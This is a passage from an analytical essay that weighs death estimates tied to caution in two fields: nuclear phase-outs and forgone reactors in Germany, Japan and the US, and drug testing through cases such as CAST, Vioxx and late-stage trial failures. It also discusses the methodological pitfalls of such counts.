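Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the effects of the first ten closures. Germany was building wind and solar power quickly at the same time, so comparing the years before and after would mislead. They therefore trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and power stations, and used it to predict what each station would have produced with and without the closures. The closures reduced nuclear output by 53.2 TWh a year. The table shows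 what replaced that output, and the number of deaths calculated by multiplying each amount by the death rates that Kharecha and Hansen used.

| Replacement | TWh a year | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hard coal | 28.5 | 817 |
| Other, mainly lignite (brown coal) | 6.2 | 178 |
| Gas | 8.3 | 23 |
| Net imports | 10.2 | not counted |
| Total | 53.2 | 1,018 |

In a more detailed calculation, Jarvis and colleagues worked out how much extra fuel each station burned and how much sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and particles it emitted as a result. To estimate the resulting deaths, they used estimates of the health damage from some 400 large coal plants across Europe, matching each German station to the nearest one. This gave about 1,100 extra deaths a year, four fifths of them from hard coal. The simple table's total is within a tenth of this, though the two methods draw on similar health research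 and could share its errors.

Another method used pollution monitors near the power stations. It relied on a European study in which an extra 5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air raised the death rate by 7 percent, or about 1.4 percent per microgram. About six million Germans live within 20 kilometres of a fossil-fuel plant, and about 67,000 of them die in an ordinary year, so one extra microgram would cause about 900 deaths. The monitors implied a smaller rise in pollution, with damage worth $4.3 billion a year, or about 540 deaths at $7.9 million each. This is lower than the other method's estimate partly because it leaves out everyone who lives further away, and coal smoke travels hundreds of kilometres.

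Deaths account for most of the cost they put on the phase-out.

| Effect | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
| More expensive electricity production | 1.6 |
| Less accident risk and nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Total | about 12 |

The fifth line values accident risk and waste at $3 per megawatt-hour, which people who fear accidents more will consider too low. Multiplying it by ten raises the benefit only to about $2 billion. Jarvis and colleagues also asked how likely an accident would have to be to justify the policy. The phase-out would cost about $250 billion over 21 years, and the highest estimates put the cost of Fukushima at $750 billion, so the chance of such an accident in Germany over that period would have to be one in three. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study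 by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, estimates a 50 percent chance of another accident on that scale somewhere in the world within 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors. If those reactors were as risky as the average, Germany's chance of such an accident over 21 years was between 0.4 and 1 percent.

In 2022 Jarvis and colleagues published a lower estimate of the cost, €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The earlier estimate of $12 billion was nearly €11 billion at 2017 exchange rates. If the estimated deaths fell in proportion, there would be roughly 300 to 800 a year, though some of the range may come from how they value a death. Even €3 billion is well above the benefit they had calculated from avoiding accidents and waste.

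The size of the loss also depends on which policy one compares with the closures. In 2000 an earlier German government had agreed to close every reactor by about 2022, but Angela Merkel's government extended their lives into the 2030s shortly before the closures. The closures removed many years of nuclear power relative to that extension, but far fewer relative to the older plan, under which several of the reactors were due to close soon anyway.

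WePlanet (2026), an environmental group that campaigns for nuclear power, gives a much higher estimate of 24,000 premature deaths from the phase-out. The group assumes that coal replaced 98 percent of the lost electricity until 2023, whereas in the estimates for 2011 to 2017 coal replaced about two thirds.

### Japan: cold homes

Closing reactors can also kill people by making electricity more expensive. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima and bought fossil fuels instead. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent, with the largest increases in regions that had depended most on nuclear power. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) used these regional differences to estimate the effect of higher prices. Where prices rose most, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper attributed about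 1,280 deaths to the higher prices between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28 percent of the population. The same rate across the country would mean about 4,500 deaths. Neither figure includes deaths from the extra air pollution.

In a 2020 brief for the Cato Institute, they compared these deaths with an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation around Fukushima and a projected 130 from radiation. They concluded that ending nuclear production had probably killed more people than the accident. The abstract of the published version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), does not include this claim.

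The 4,500 deaths should be compared with the deaths the shutdown prevented from further accidents, not with those from the Fukushima accident, which had already happened. Japan had about an eighth of the world's reactors. At the accident rates estimated by Wheatley and colleagues, the chance of another accident as severe as Fukushima in Japan over four years was about half a percent at most. If a second accident would have killed as many people as the first, the shutdown prevented about seven deaths on average. The true risk may have been several times higher, because Japanese reactors face more earthquakes and tsunamis than most and the disaster had just exposed serious failures in the country's safety rules. Even at ten times the risk, the shutdown would have prevented fewer than a hundred deaths.

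Most of the deaths from the accident itself came from the evacuation, which was also a precaution. Many of the dead were old people the authorities had moved out of hospitals and nursing homes.

### Reactors that nobody built

The German and Japanese reactors had already been built, and most could have kept running, so the main thing to estimate is what replaced them. When the San Onofre station in California stopped in 2012, gas plants in the state replaced most of its output. The station had produced about 16 TWh a year. At the rates above, generating that much electricity causes about 45 deaths a year with gas, compared with 460 with coal.

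Researchers must also estimate whether, where and when anyone would have built a reactor that was never built. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, tried to do this for the period after the Chernobyl accident. The number of reactors in the world had grown rapidly until 1986 and then nearly levelled off. On average, each of 34 countries added 0.301 fewer reactors a year after the accident than before it. Over 38 years this comes to 0.301 × 34 × 38, or 389 missing reactors, almost all in democracies.

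Makarin and colleagues then found from satellite measurements of haze that the air became clearer in the city nearest to a new nuclear plant. They converted the improvement into gains in life expectancy for people living nearby. On average, a new plant saved 816,058 life-years. Multiplying that by 389 gives about 318 million life-years lost because of Chernobyl. They call the calculation preliminary and warn readers not to take it literally.

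The estimate is almost certainly far too high. It multiplies the effect of a whole plant, which often has two or more reactors, by the number of missing reactors. If the typical plant has two, the total halves. The estimate also credits a reactor that would have opened in 2023 with as many life-years as one that would have opened in 1987. And new plants may go up in places where governments are also closing dirty factories or cleaning up coal plants, so some of the measured benefit may come from those changes.

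The death rates per TWh allow a rough check of the figure of 318 million life-years. If the 389 reactors had opened at a steady pace over 38 years, they would have run for about 7,400 reactor-years and produced around 52,000 TWh. That would have prevented about 140,000 deaths if they replaced gas and 1.5 million if they replaced coal. At ten life-years lost per death, 318 million life-years equal about 32 million deaths, more than twenty times the coal estimate.

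The estimated number of missing reactors is doubtful for the same reason as Peltzman's estimate of missing drugs. It attributes the whole slowdown in construction after 1986 to Chernobyl, although the collapse in the price of oil that year also contributed.

### Why American utilities stopped ordering

Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) concludes from this research that Chernobyl ended the construction of nuclear plants in the United States. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) attributes the decline in construction to an earlier accident, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. People living nearby received, on average, less radiation from the accident than they would get from background sources in two days. The study compares the United States with a weighted mix of other countries and estimates that,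 without the accident, the United States would now have 200 more reactors. It attributes 2.3 million premature deaths to the lost nuclear power.

Much of that total depends on the assumption that reactors would otherwise have become about three times as powerful, which Poberejsky and Gex inferred from finding fewer American patents in nuclear physics after 1979. But France and Japan kept building reactors through the 1980s and 1990s, and none of theirs was nearly that powerful.

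The dates of reactor orders suggest that neither accident was the main cause. The number of operating reactors kept rising through the 1980s because utilities were finishing plants they had ordered many years before. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and after 1978 they ordered none for about three decades. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7 percent a year until 1973, but growth then slowed to between 2 and 3 percent. Utilities no longer needed most of the plants they had planned, and coal was cheap.

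Costs were also rising before the Three Mile Island accident. Jessica Lovering and colleagues (2016) found that American reactors begun in 1967 cost about $600 to $900 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, excluding interest. Reactors begun five years later cost $1,800 to $2,500, even though utilities finished them before the accident. Most of those still under construction in 1979 cost $3,000 to $6,000.

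Regulation explains part of this increase. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, often changed its requirements during construction, so builders had to tear out and replace finished work. But Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attributed more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising workers. Some of these expenses came from safety rules and others from poor management. Utilities also made mistakes. One group in Washington State tried to build five reactors of three different designs at once and defaulted on its bonds.

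Interest rates make it even harder to estimate how much regulation cost, because a delay adds more to the cost of a plant when rates are higher. The table shows what a utility owes at the end of construction for each dollar it borrowed at the start.

| Interest rate | Six-year construction | Twelve-year construction |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $1.42 | $2.01 |
| 12% | $1.97 | $3.90 |

A six-year delay adds 59 cents at the lower rate and $1.93 at the higher one. American interest rates peaked in 1980 and 1981, just as the NRC was imposing new rules after Three Mile Island.

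The Three Mile Island accident still hurt the nuclear industry. About 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations came before it, but by then utilities had abandoned only three reactors already under construction. From 1980 to 1984 they abandoned 32. Some of these would have failed anyway because of high interest rates and weak demand, but new rules and public fear very likely led utilities to abandon others.

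Public opposition was partly organised. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, members of Congress voted against nuclear power more often when they had received more money from fossil fuel companies, which had not been the case before. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began making more speeches against it. An earlier paper, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that the slowdown was greater in democracies with large reserves of fossil fuels. But many people opposed nuclear power without being lobbied. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out.

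The evidence therefore supports blaming caution for some of the missing American reactors, but not for 200 of them. China's recent reactors, which took four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each, show that modern plants need not be slow or expensive. But China also has cheaper labour, state loans and builders with constant practice.

### The accidents that caution may have prevented

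More reactors would probably have meant more accidents. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had three major accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the 7,400 reactor-years in Makarin's calculation would have led to about one more. An accident as deadly as Chernobyl would have killed 60,000 people, according to the highest of the projections above. That is fewer than the 140,000 deaths the reactors would have prevented by replacing gas.

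This comparison leaves out that an accident can empty towns for years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The past accident rate also comes from a strictly regulated industry, and nobody knows how much higher it would have been under the lighter rules that might have made more reactors affordable.

Caution has probably made nuclear power more dangerous in one respect. Democracies built few new reactors after Chernobyl, so they kept old ones running longer, and Makarin and colleagues found that older reactors have more incidents. Engineers calculate that the newest designs will suffer core damage 3 to 60 times per 100 million reactor-years, compared with 1,000 times for older designs. Such calculations have been too optimistic before. The figure for older designs implies one damaged core per 100,000 reactor-years, but five cores have melted in the three major accidents, or one per 4,000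 reactor-years. The new designs are probably safer, but nobody has run them long enough to show by how much.

### Faster licensing

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. Approval had previously taken six to seven years, according to Makarin and colleagues. He also ordered the agency to reconsider the linear no-threshold assumption, on which many of its radiation limits depend. In December 2025 the NRC finished its safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming. The review took about 18 months instead of the scheduled 27, but it covered only construction, and TerraPower needs a separate licence to operate the reactor.

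Saving nine months on a review helps less if construction still takes a decade. The last two reactors finished in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion against an original estimate of $14 billion, and opened about seven years late. Energy Monitor objects that a Western reactor started now would take 15 to 20 years and replace fossil fuels only in the 2040s, while batteries are making wind and solar power more useful every year. As with beta blockers, the number of lives saved depends on the alternatives. A reactor that replaces a mixture of gas, wind and solar power saves far fewer lives than one that replaced coal in 1985. The same article supports extending the lives of existing plants, which can reduce pollution immediately.

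TerraPower does not expect its reactor to run before about 2030, so it is too early to measure any effect of the new rules on air pollution or deaths.

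## Harm that testing prevented

A treatment can kill people without anyone noticing if the deaths look like deaths from the disease. When a trial shows that a treatment does this, some patients survive who would otherwise have died, and they never find out that the trial saved them. Estimating their number takes the same kind of arithmetic as estimating deaths from delay.

### The heart drugs that raised the death rate

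After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and most assumed this would prevent deaths. Researchers who reviewed the trials in 1983 found no evidence that it did, according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*, but doctors kept prescribing them. The FDA then approved two newer drugs, flecainide and encainide, for mild irregular heartbeats as well as life-threatening ones. They went on sale in 1986 and 1987, and by 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking them.

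The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a federal research agency, began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in June 1987 to find out whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives. It planned to enrol 4,400 heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. As the *Preliminary report* (1989) describes, every patient first tried one or more of three drugs: flecainide, encainide and moricizine. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 75 percent of patients, and only these patients, for whom the drugs already seemed to be working, entered the main trial. There they received either the drug that had suppressed their extra beats or a placebo.

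The organisers stopped giving flecainide and encainide in April 1989. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, or one extra death for every 21 people treated (Journal Watch, 1991).

Klein and Tabarrok's argument that the harm from bad drugs becomes obvious holds for thalidomide and practolol, because the injuries they caused were unusual. But when a heart attack survivor dies suddenly, doctors blame the heart attack. The drugs gave little other warning, since fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were about as common with them as with a placebo, according to the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. A pilot study had not revealed the danger either. It divided 502 patients among four drugs and a placebo, or about 100 per group, but detecting a rise in deaths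 from 3.5 to 8.3 percent takes about 370 per group by the formula used earlier for AIDS trials.

### From 3,000 deaths to 50,000

In his book *Deadly Medicine*, the journalist Thomas Moore claimed that drugs for irregular heartbeats had killed more than 50,000 people during the two years CAST was enrolling patients. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues quote and dispute this claim in *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration Approval of Flecainide and Encainide* (1997).

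CAST gives a starting point for checking it. After one year, 95 percent of the placebo group and 90 percent of the drug group were alive, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). So for people like the patients in CAST:

extra deaths per year = people taking the drugs × 0.05

Many of the 200,000 people taking the two drugs differed from the patients in CAST. Some had never had a heart attack, and others had far more dangerous heart rhythms. The two drugs had at most 20 percent of the market, so perhaps a million people were taking some drug of the same broad class.

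| People who faced the extra risk found in CAST | Extra deaths per year |
|---|---|
| A quarter of those on flecainide or encainide | 2,500 |
| Everyone on flecainide or encainide | 10,000 |
| Half of those on any drug of the class | 25,000 |
| Everyone on any drug of the class | 50,000 |

Moore's figure of about 25,000 a year depends on the assumption that the older drugs, which CAST did not test, were also deadly. Some related drugs probably were. In a small trial of lorcainide described in *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, nine of 48 patients on the drug died, compared with one of 47 on placebo. But nobody has such evidence for every drug in the class.

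At a 1991 congressional hearing, Representative Ted Weiss cited a much lower estimate of up to 3,000 deaths among patients with milder irregular heartbeats who took flecainide or encainide. According to Pink Sheet, the estimate came from an informal survey of cardiologists. It is not much better founded than Moore's figure, because cardiologists could not tell which of their patients the drugs had killed.

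Anderson and colleagues looked for the deaths in national statistics. The death rate from coronary heart disease fell steadily, from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 110 in 1988, when sales of the two drugs were near their peak, and 103 in 1990, after sales had collapsed. An extra 25,000 deaths a year would have raised the rate by about 10 per 100,000, but Anderson and colleagues found no such increase. They calculated that even 6,000 extra deaths a year would have shown up.

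This is good evidence that the two new drugs did not add deaths on the scale Moore described. It is weaker evidence against his total, because sales of the whole class fell slightly while the new drugs were spreading. If patients were switching from older drugs that were just as dangerous, the national death rate already included the victims. In that case the FDA's approvals added few deaths, and most of the harm came from a mistaken belief that doctors had held for years. (Pratt had himself chaired the FDA's advisory committee on heart drugs.)

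Like Gieringer's claim, this one grew as others repeated it. Testing Treatments repeats an estimate that the drugs killed more Americans every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. About 47,000 Americans died in action in that war, so the estimate is nearly twice Moore's yearly rate.

Doctors may also have applied the CAST results too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that guidelines extended the warning about flecainide to people with other heart conditions without any direct evidence. Some of those patients may now be going without a useful drug.

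### Vioxx

The FDA approved rofecoxib, a painkiller for arthritis and other conditions that Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. Its selling point was that it caused fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers. Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, told senators that a Merck study completed before approval had found a nearly sevenfold increase in heart attacks.

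In November 2000 a larger Merck trial called VIGOR showed five times as many heart attacks on high-dose Vioxx as on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck said this was because naproxen protected the heart. The FDA added the finding to the label in 2002, but outside the "Warnings" section, and Graham said that doctors prescribed the high dose as often as before. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another of its trials, APPROVe, showed that the drug nearly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo.

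Graham estimated the damage with a calculation of this form:

extra cases = years of use × ordinary rate of heart attacks × (relative risk − 1)

Relative risk is how many times as likely a heart attack is on the drug as off it. Suppose patients take a drug for a combined one million years, and 8 in 1,000 would have a heart attack each year without it. A relative risk of 1.5 would mean 4,000 extra heart attacks, 2 would mean 8,000, and 5 would mean 32,000.

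Graham first took his relative risks from the records of 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer. Compared with Celebrex, a similar painkiller, low-dose Vioxx raised the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death 1.5 times and high-dose Vioxx 3.7 times. PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004) reports that this gave 27,785 extra cases between 1999 and 2003. When he used the higher risks from Merck's two trials, his estimate rose to between 88,000 and 139,000 extra cases. The version he and colleagues published in 2005 took the ordinary rate of heart attacks from earlier studies, where it varied from 7.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 people a year. That variation accounts for nearly all of the gap between 88,000 and 139,000.

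Graham also told the senators that 30 to 40 percent of these people had probably died. The Los Angeles Times (2004) calculated that this implies 26,000 to 55,600 deaths, and reported that Graham's superior at the FDA disputed the estimates.

Some of the relative risks may be too high. If naproxen prevents a fifth of heart attacks, for example, the true relative risk of high-dose Vioxx is 4 instead of 5, and the estimated number of extra cases at that dose falls by a quarter. The estimate also leaves out the risks of the drugs patients would have taken instead. In VIGOR, patients on naproxen had about twice as many serious stomach problems as those on Vioxx, and a 2013 analysis of many trials found that diclofenac, another older painkiller, is about as bad for the heart as drugs like Vioxx.

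Kazman's estimate that the delay to streptokinase caused 22,000 deaths has the same weaknesses as Graham's total, since he too scaled up a trial result and ignored other treatments. There is little reason to accept one figure and reject the other.

Even Graham's lowest figure for deaths is more than twice Gieringer's worst case of 10,000 casualties a decade. Gieringer could list only disasters that someone had noticed, so his count would miss a drug that killed people through heart attacks. But the FDA had approved Vioxx, flecainide and encainide, so approval failed to prevent the harm they caused. Evidence of the harm that testing prevented has to come from the drugs it stopped.

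### What testing screens out

The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* explains that, for the agency's review of pre-1962 drugs, panels of specialists from the National Academy of Sciences rated more than 3,400 products. The agency eventually withdrew about 35 percent of them.

The 35 percent is the share of drugs that lacked good evidence that they worked. Not all of them were useless, and some of the withdrawals were probably mistakes. The panels rated some drugs "probably" or "possibly" effective, sometimes because their members disagreed, and the FDA withdrew those too unless the company quickly produced convincing trials. Few companies would pay for a large trial of an old drug. Psychiatric drugs did especially badly, with 33 of 68 withdrawn. The panel judged one sedative mainly on a trial in 17 restless elderly patients and set aside two small studies with good results.

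Results for newer drugs are more informative because companies had already tested them in patients. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2016) followed 640 new drugs that entered their final trials between 1998 and 2008.

| Outcome by 2015 | Drugs |
|---|---|
| Approved by the FDA | 230 |
| Approved only in other countries | 66 |
| Failed because they did not work well enough | 195 |
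| Failed because they were unsafe | 59 |
| Failed for commercial reasons | 74 |
| Failed for other reasons | 16 |

About 40 percent of these drugs turned out to be ineffective or unsafe, although each had looked promising enough for a company to pay for a large trial. We should expect a high failure rate even if the earlier trials were sound. Suppose 100 drugs enter mid-stage trials and 20 of them work. If 16 of those 20 pass, along with a tenth of the other 80, then 24 drugs advance, and the 8 that don't work, a third of the total, will fail in the large trials.

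The FDA's *22 Case Studies* (2017) describes 22 products that failed in their final trials. Of these, 14 were ineffective, one was unsafe and seven were both. The agency published the collection that January, when several critics of its standards were rumoured candidates to run it. The FDA picked the cases to make a point, so they can't be used to estimate how often products fail, but some of them show how much harm a promising product could have done.

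Torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug, raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol in mid-stage trials. In the final trial of about 15,000 patients, 93 people died on torcetrapib and 59 on placebo over roughly 18 months. At that rate, about 3,000 more people would have died each year for every million taking it. Semagacestat, an Alzheimer's drug, reduced the protein that many researchers blame for the disease, but patients who took it declined faster than those on placebo.

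For most of these products, nobody knows what would have happened under lighter rules. Pfizer, for example, might have run its trial anyway. The CoStar stent, a drug-coated tube that holds open a narrowed heart artery, is an exception. European regulators approved it based on a small study, and doctors there used it widely. The FDA required a large trial, in which 11 percent of patients with the CoStar had a serious heart problem or a renewed blockage within eight months, compared with 6.9 percent of those with a rival stent. For every 1,000 Americans who would have received the CoStar, the FDA's requirement spared about 41 from such an event.

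### Knowledge that no seller would pay for

Defenders of mandatory trials argue that the trials produce knowledge companies would not otherwise pay for. A company that runs a large trial bears the whole cost, and a bad result can destroy its product, while its competitors and their patients can use the result for free. Pink Sheet's *Lilly Decabid and Knoll Rythmol Use Should Be Limited to Life-Threatening Arrhythmias* reports that after CAST, the FDA's advisers voted seven to three to restrict two other companies' drugs. None of the companies involved had a commercial reason to look for what CAST found.

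When no one is obliged to publish trial results, evidence of harm can go unreported for years, as it did with lorcainide. The researchers ran their trial in 1980 and put the extra deaths down to chance. The company dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results did not appear until 1993. Earlier publication might have warned doctors about similar drugs. Journals published the main trial results for only six of the 74 drugs in the table that failed for commercial reasons.

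That also weakens the argument for approval rules, since requiring companies to run trials does not by itself make them publish the results. Journals published results for only 40 percent of all the failed drugs. American law has since required companies to post more of their results in a public database.

Vioxx is a better example of what the rules achieve. Merck ran the APPROVe trial to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel, a use the company could not advertise without FDA approval. According to Applied Clinical Trials, the agency argued in 2017 that companies would have less reason to run such trials if they could promote unapproved uses more freely.

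Surgery offers a rough comparison with drugs, because surgeons do not need the FDA's approval for a new operation. Of the 755 trials that the National Institutes of Health supported in 1975, 535 tested drugs and only 25 tested surgical procedures, according to *Current Assessment Activities*, a chapter of a 1978 report for Congress. But public money paid for these trials, and operations are harder to test against a placebo, so the approval rules explain at most part of the gap.

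Approval may also sustain trust. Suppose half of all new drugs are worth $100 to a patient and the rest are worthless. Patients who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than $50. If a good drug costs $60 to develop and make, companies will stop making good drugs, and only worthless ones will remain on sale. A certificate that patients trust solves this problem because they can then identify the good drugs and will pay up to $100 for them.

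Certification need not come from a government. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* cites off-label prescribing as a market that works with little regulation. CAST gives a reason for caution about relying on doctors' judgment, since they had prescribed heart-rhythm drugs for years on a plausible theory that was wrong. But the FDA had accepted the same theory when it approved flecainide and encainide for mild cases.

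### Could the trials come after release?

Critics of the FDA reply that companies could sell drugs sooner and test them afterwards. CAST seems to support this view, because it took place after the FDA had approved the drugs and within 22 months found a danger that the agency's review had missed. Sales of the two drugs then fell by 75 percent.

But the government paid for CAST, and the companies could sell the drugs while it ran. At 2,500 to 10,000 deaths a year, flecainide and encainide would have killed about 4,600 to 18,000 people in those 22 months. Some of these people would otherwise have taken an older drug that was also dangerous, so fewer died because the trial came late. A trial before approval could have prevented those deaths, but it would also have made people with life-threatening heart rhythms wait, unless the FDA had approved the drugs for them alone.

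The agency took a similar approach with moricizine, the third drug in CAST. It approved the drug only for life-threatening arrhythmias, on its advisers' condition that the company run a further trial, according to the Pink Sheet's *DuPont's Ethmozine Approved for Treating Life-Threatening Arrhythmias*. CAST kept testing moricizine in patients with milder arrhythmias until August 1991, when the organisers stopped the trial because too many patients were dying. The narrow approval gave access to the patients with most to gain while limiting the harm to others.

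A trial after release also helps only if someone acts on the results. Nearly four years passed between the publication of the VIGOR trial and the withdrawal of Vioxx. In 1997 the FDA approved Posicor, a blood-pressure drug, although the results of a trial in 2,400 patients were still sealed. Lemuel Moye, a biostatistician advising the agency, said "I'm afraid that we are rushing into this", according to the Los Angeles Times' *POSICOR*. The manufacturer withdrew the drug a year later because it interacted dangerously with other medicines.

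Removing a drug that doctors have used for decades is harder still. The FDA is still reviewing drugs from before 1962. It issued its latest decision, on a group of hormone combinations, in May 2026. A few cases remain open, including one on a long-acting form of the heart drug nitroglycerin, and companies may keep selling those products until the FDA decides.

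## Why the deaths are hard to count

Estimates of the deaths from a delay can differ tenfold even when researchers agree on the medical facts. Gieringer used the FDA's own figure for the lives that the beta blocker timolol would save each year, but his totals ranged from 4,000 to 70,000 depending on the date he counted from. Researchers also have to choose an alternative rule for comparison, decide how much of the wait the regulator caused, and consider whether something else would have delayed the product anyway. They have to guess how quickly people would have used it and whether it would have prevented deaths or only postponed them, and decide whether to count products that nobody developed.

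| Case | Alternative assumed | Other causes of the wait or loss | Use assumed | Unit | Missing products counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streptokinase | No review | None | Every patient in hospital | Deaths | No |
| Timolol, highest total | Approval on the first small trials | Large trial still to run | Every suitable patient | Deaths | No |
| All new drugs, 1950–77 | No review | Doctors slow to treat blood pressure | As observed | Deaths | No |
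| 1962 amendments | No effectiveness rule | Thalidomide scare | From sales | Dollars | Yes |
| User fees | Reviews as slow as before | Reviews perhaps speeding up already | From sales | Life-years, converted from dollars | No |
| Early cancer drugs | Waiting for the confirmatory trial | None | Actual patients | Life-years | No |
| COVID-19 vaccine in nursing homes | Two to three weeks sooner | Few doses | 80 percent | Deaths | No |
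| German reactors | Reactors keep running | Older plan to close them | Actual output | Deaths | No |
| Golden rice in India | On sale from about 2002 | Breeding unfinished | Assumed | Life-years, including disability | No |

### How much each judgment matters

The death count often depends most on the alternative chosen for comparison, as the timolol totals show. It can also be unclear whether to blame the law or the people applying it. FDA staff told Seidman that one official, who distrusted what drug companies told him, had the power to block heart drugs, and that the agency approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972. Managers began to remove such obstacles in 1970 without any change in the law. If the staff were right, one reviewer caused some of the American lag in heart drugs, and that part of the lag could be ended without repealing the 1962 amendments.

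Other bottlenecks can matter as much as approval, because a product reaches people only when the last requirement is met. Suppose a company applies in January, the regulator approves the drug in December, and the factory cannot ship it before October. Instant approval would have brought the drug forward by two months, not eleven. This is one reason an estimate for the COVID-19 vaccine that allows for the shortage of doses comes to fewer than 10,000 lives, while a looser one reaches 100,000. But the requirements are not independent, since a company that expects quick approval may build its factory sooner.

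Removing one obstacle does not always shorten the wait. In 2012 Congress introduced user fees for generic drugs, the cheap copies that other companies may sell once a patent expires. The fees were meant to pay for faster reviews, as they had for new drugs, but the median time to approval rose from 32 to 42 months by 2015, according to Mulligan. He suggests that the earlier law on new drugs worked because companies, patients and the FDA all gained from it, whereas faster approval of generics takes money from the companies already selling the drug.

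Assumptions about how widely a drug would be used change the totals less, at least for drugs doctors already understand. For beta blockers, assuming full use roughly doubles the estimate.

Counting postponed deaths as prevented ones can cause a larger error. Suppose 10,000 people a year die of a disease, and a new drug gives each of them six more months. Delaying the drug by two years takes six months from each of 20,000 people, or 10,000 life-years, which is equivalent to 1,000 deaths at ten life-years per death. When the drug is introduced, deaths fall to 5,000 in the first year, because half of them move into the next year, and then return to 10,000. Someone who saw only the first year might conclude that the drug saves 5,000 lives a year and that a two-year delay causes 10,000 deaths.

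Peltzman's estimate is the only one in the table that includes drugs nobody developed. Leaving them out makes the other totals too low, possibly by a lot, but including them means valuing drugs that have no trial results, patients or sales.

Errors in these judgments multiply. If four of them are each too high by a factor of two, the estimate is too high by a factor of 16. Some errors offset each other, since an estimate that overstates how widely a drug would have been used may also leave out lost drugs, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

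### Choosing the drugs in hindsight

Streptokinase and timolol became famous examples of delay because they worked, but the same rules were also holding back drugs that did not.

Suppose ten new drugs await two years of testing. One would save 1,000 lives a year, three would each kill 200 people a year, and six would do nothing. Testing delays the useful drug, so 2,000 people die whom it would have saved. But testing also keeps the three harmful drugs off the market, where together they would have killed 600 people a year until someone noticed. A critic who looks back only at the successful drug will count the 2,000 deaths and leave out the deaths that testing prevented.

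| Time taken to catch the harm | Lives saved by early release | Lives lost to harmful drugs | Effect of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2,000 | 1,200 | Costs 800 lives |
| 5 years | 2,000 | 3,000 | Saves 1,000 lives |

The two sides balance at three years and four months. Both rows are realistic, since CAST took 22 months to expose the danger of two heart-rhythm drugs and Vioxx stayed on sale for more than five years. The answer therefore depends heavily on how well doctors and regulators monitor a drug after its release, which we can't learn from a list of delayed successes.

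The example also assumes that patients who need the good drug get it. If all ten drugs treat the same disease and nobody knows which one works, each might go to a tenth of the patients. The good drug would then save 100 lives a year and the harmful ones would kill 60, so early release would save only 40 lives a year. With testing, nobody benefits for two years, but afterwards every patient can take the good drug, which saves 1,000 lives a year. Unless doctors could learn from ordinary practice which drug works, testing would make up for the lives lost to the delay about a month after the drug's release.

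Critics of lax regulation can make the same mistake in reverse. Citing only Vioxx and thalidomide is as selective as citing only streptokinase and timolol. Seidman pointed out in 1977 that for almost any drug the FDA has approved, one can show that the evidence fell short of the highest standards and that the drug will injure somebody. The approval then looks unwise if one ignores the patients the drug helps.

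Researchers can avoid the problem by taking every drug that went through a given process, including those that later failed, as Naci and colleagues did with 90 early cancer approvals. The problem also doesn't arise with generic drugs, because patients have taken the original for years and officials already know that it works. Delaying a generic mostly costs money. Mulligan cites an FDA finding that a generic sells for only 6 percent less than the brand when it has one maker, but 48 percent less when it has two. In 2015 about a quarter of the markets for generics had only one maker, so a three-and-a-half-year wait for a second was a real loss to buyers.

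### Golden rice

Golden rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children in poor countries. In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years since 2002 because of the crop's delayed introduction. Their total includes years lived with blindness and other disabilities, so it cannot be converted directly into deaths.

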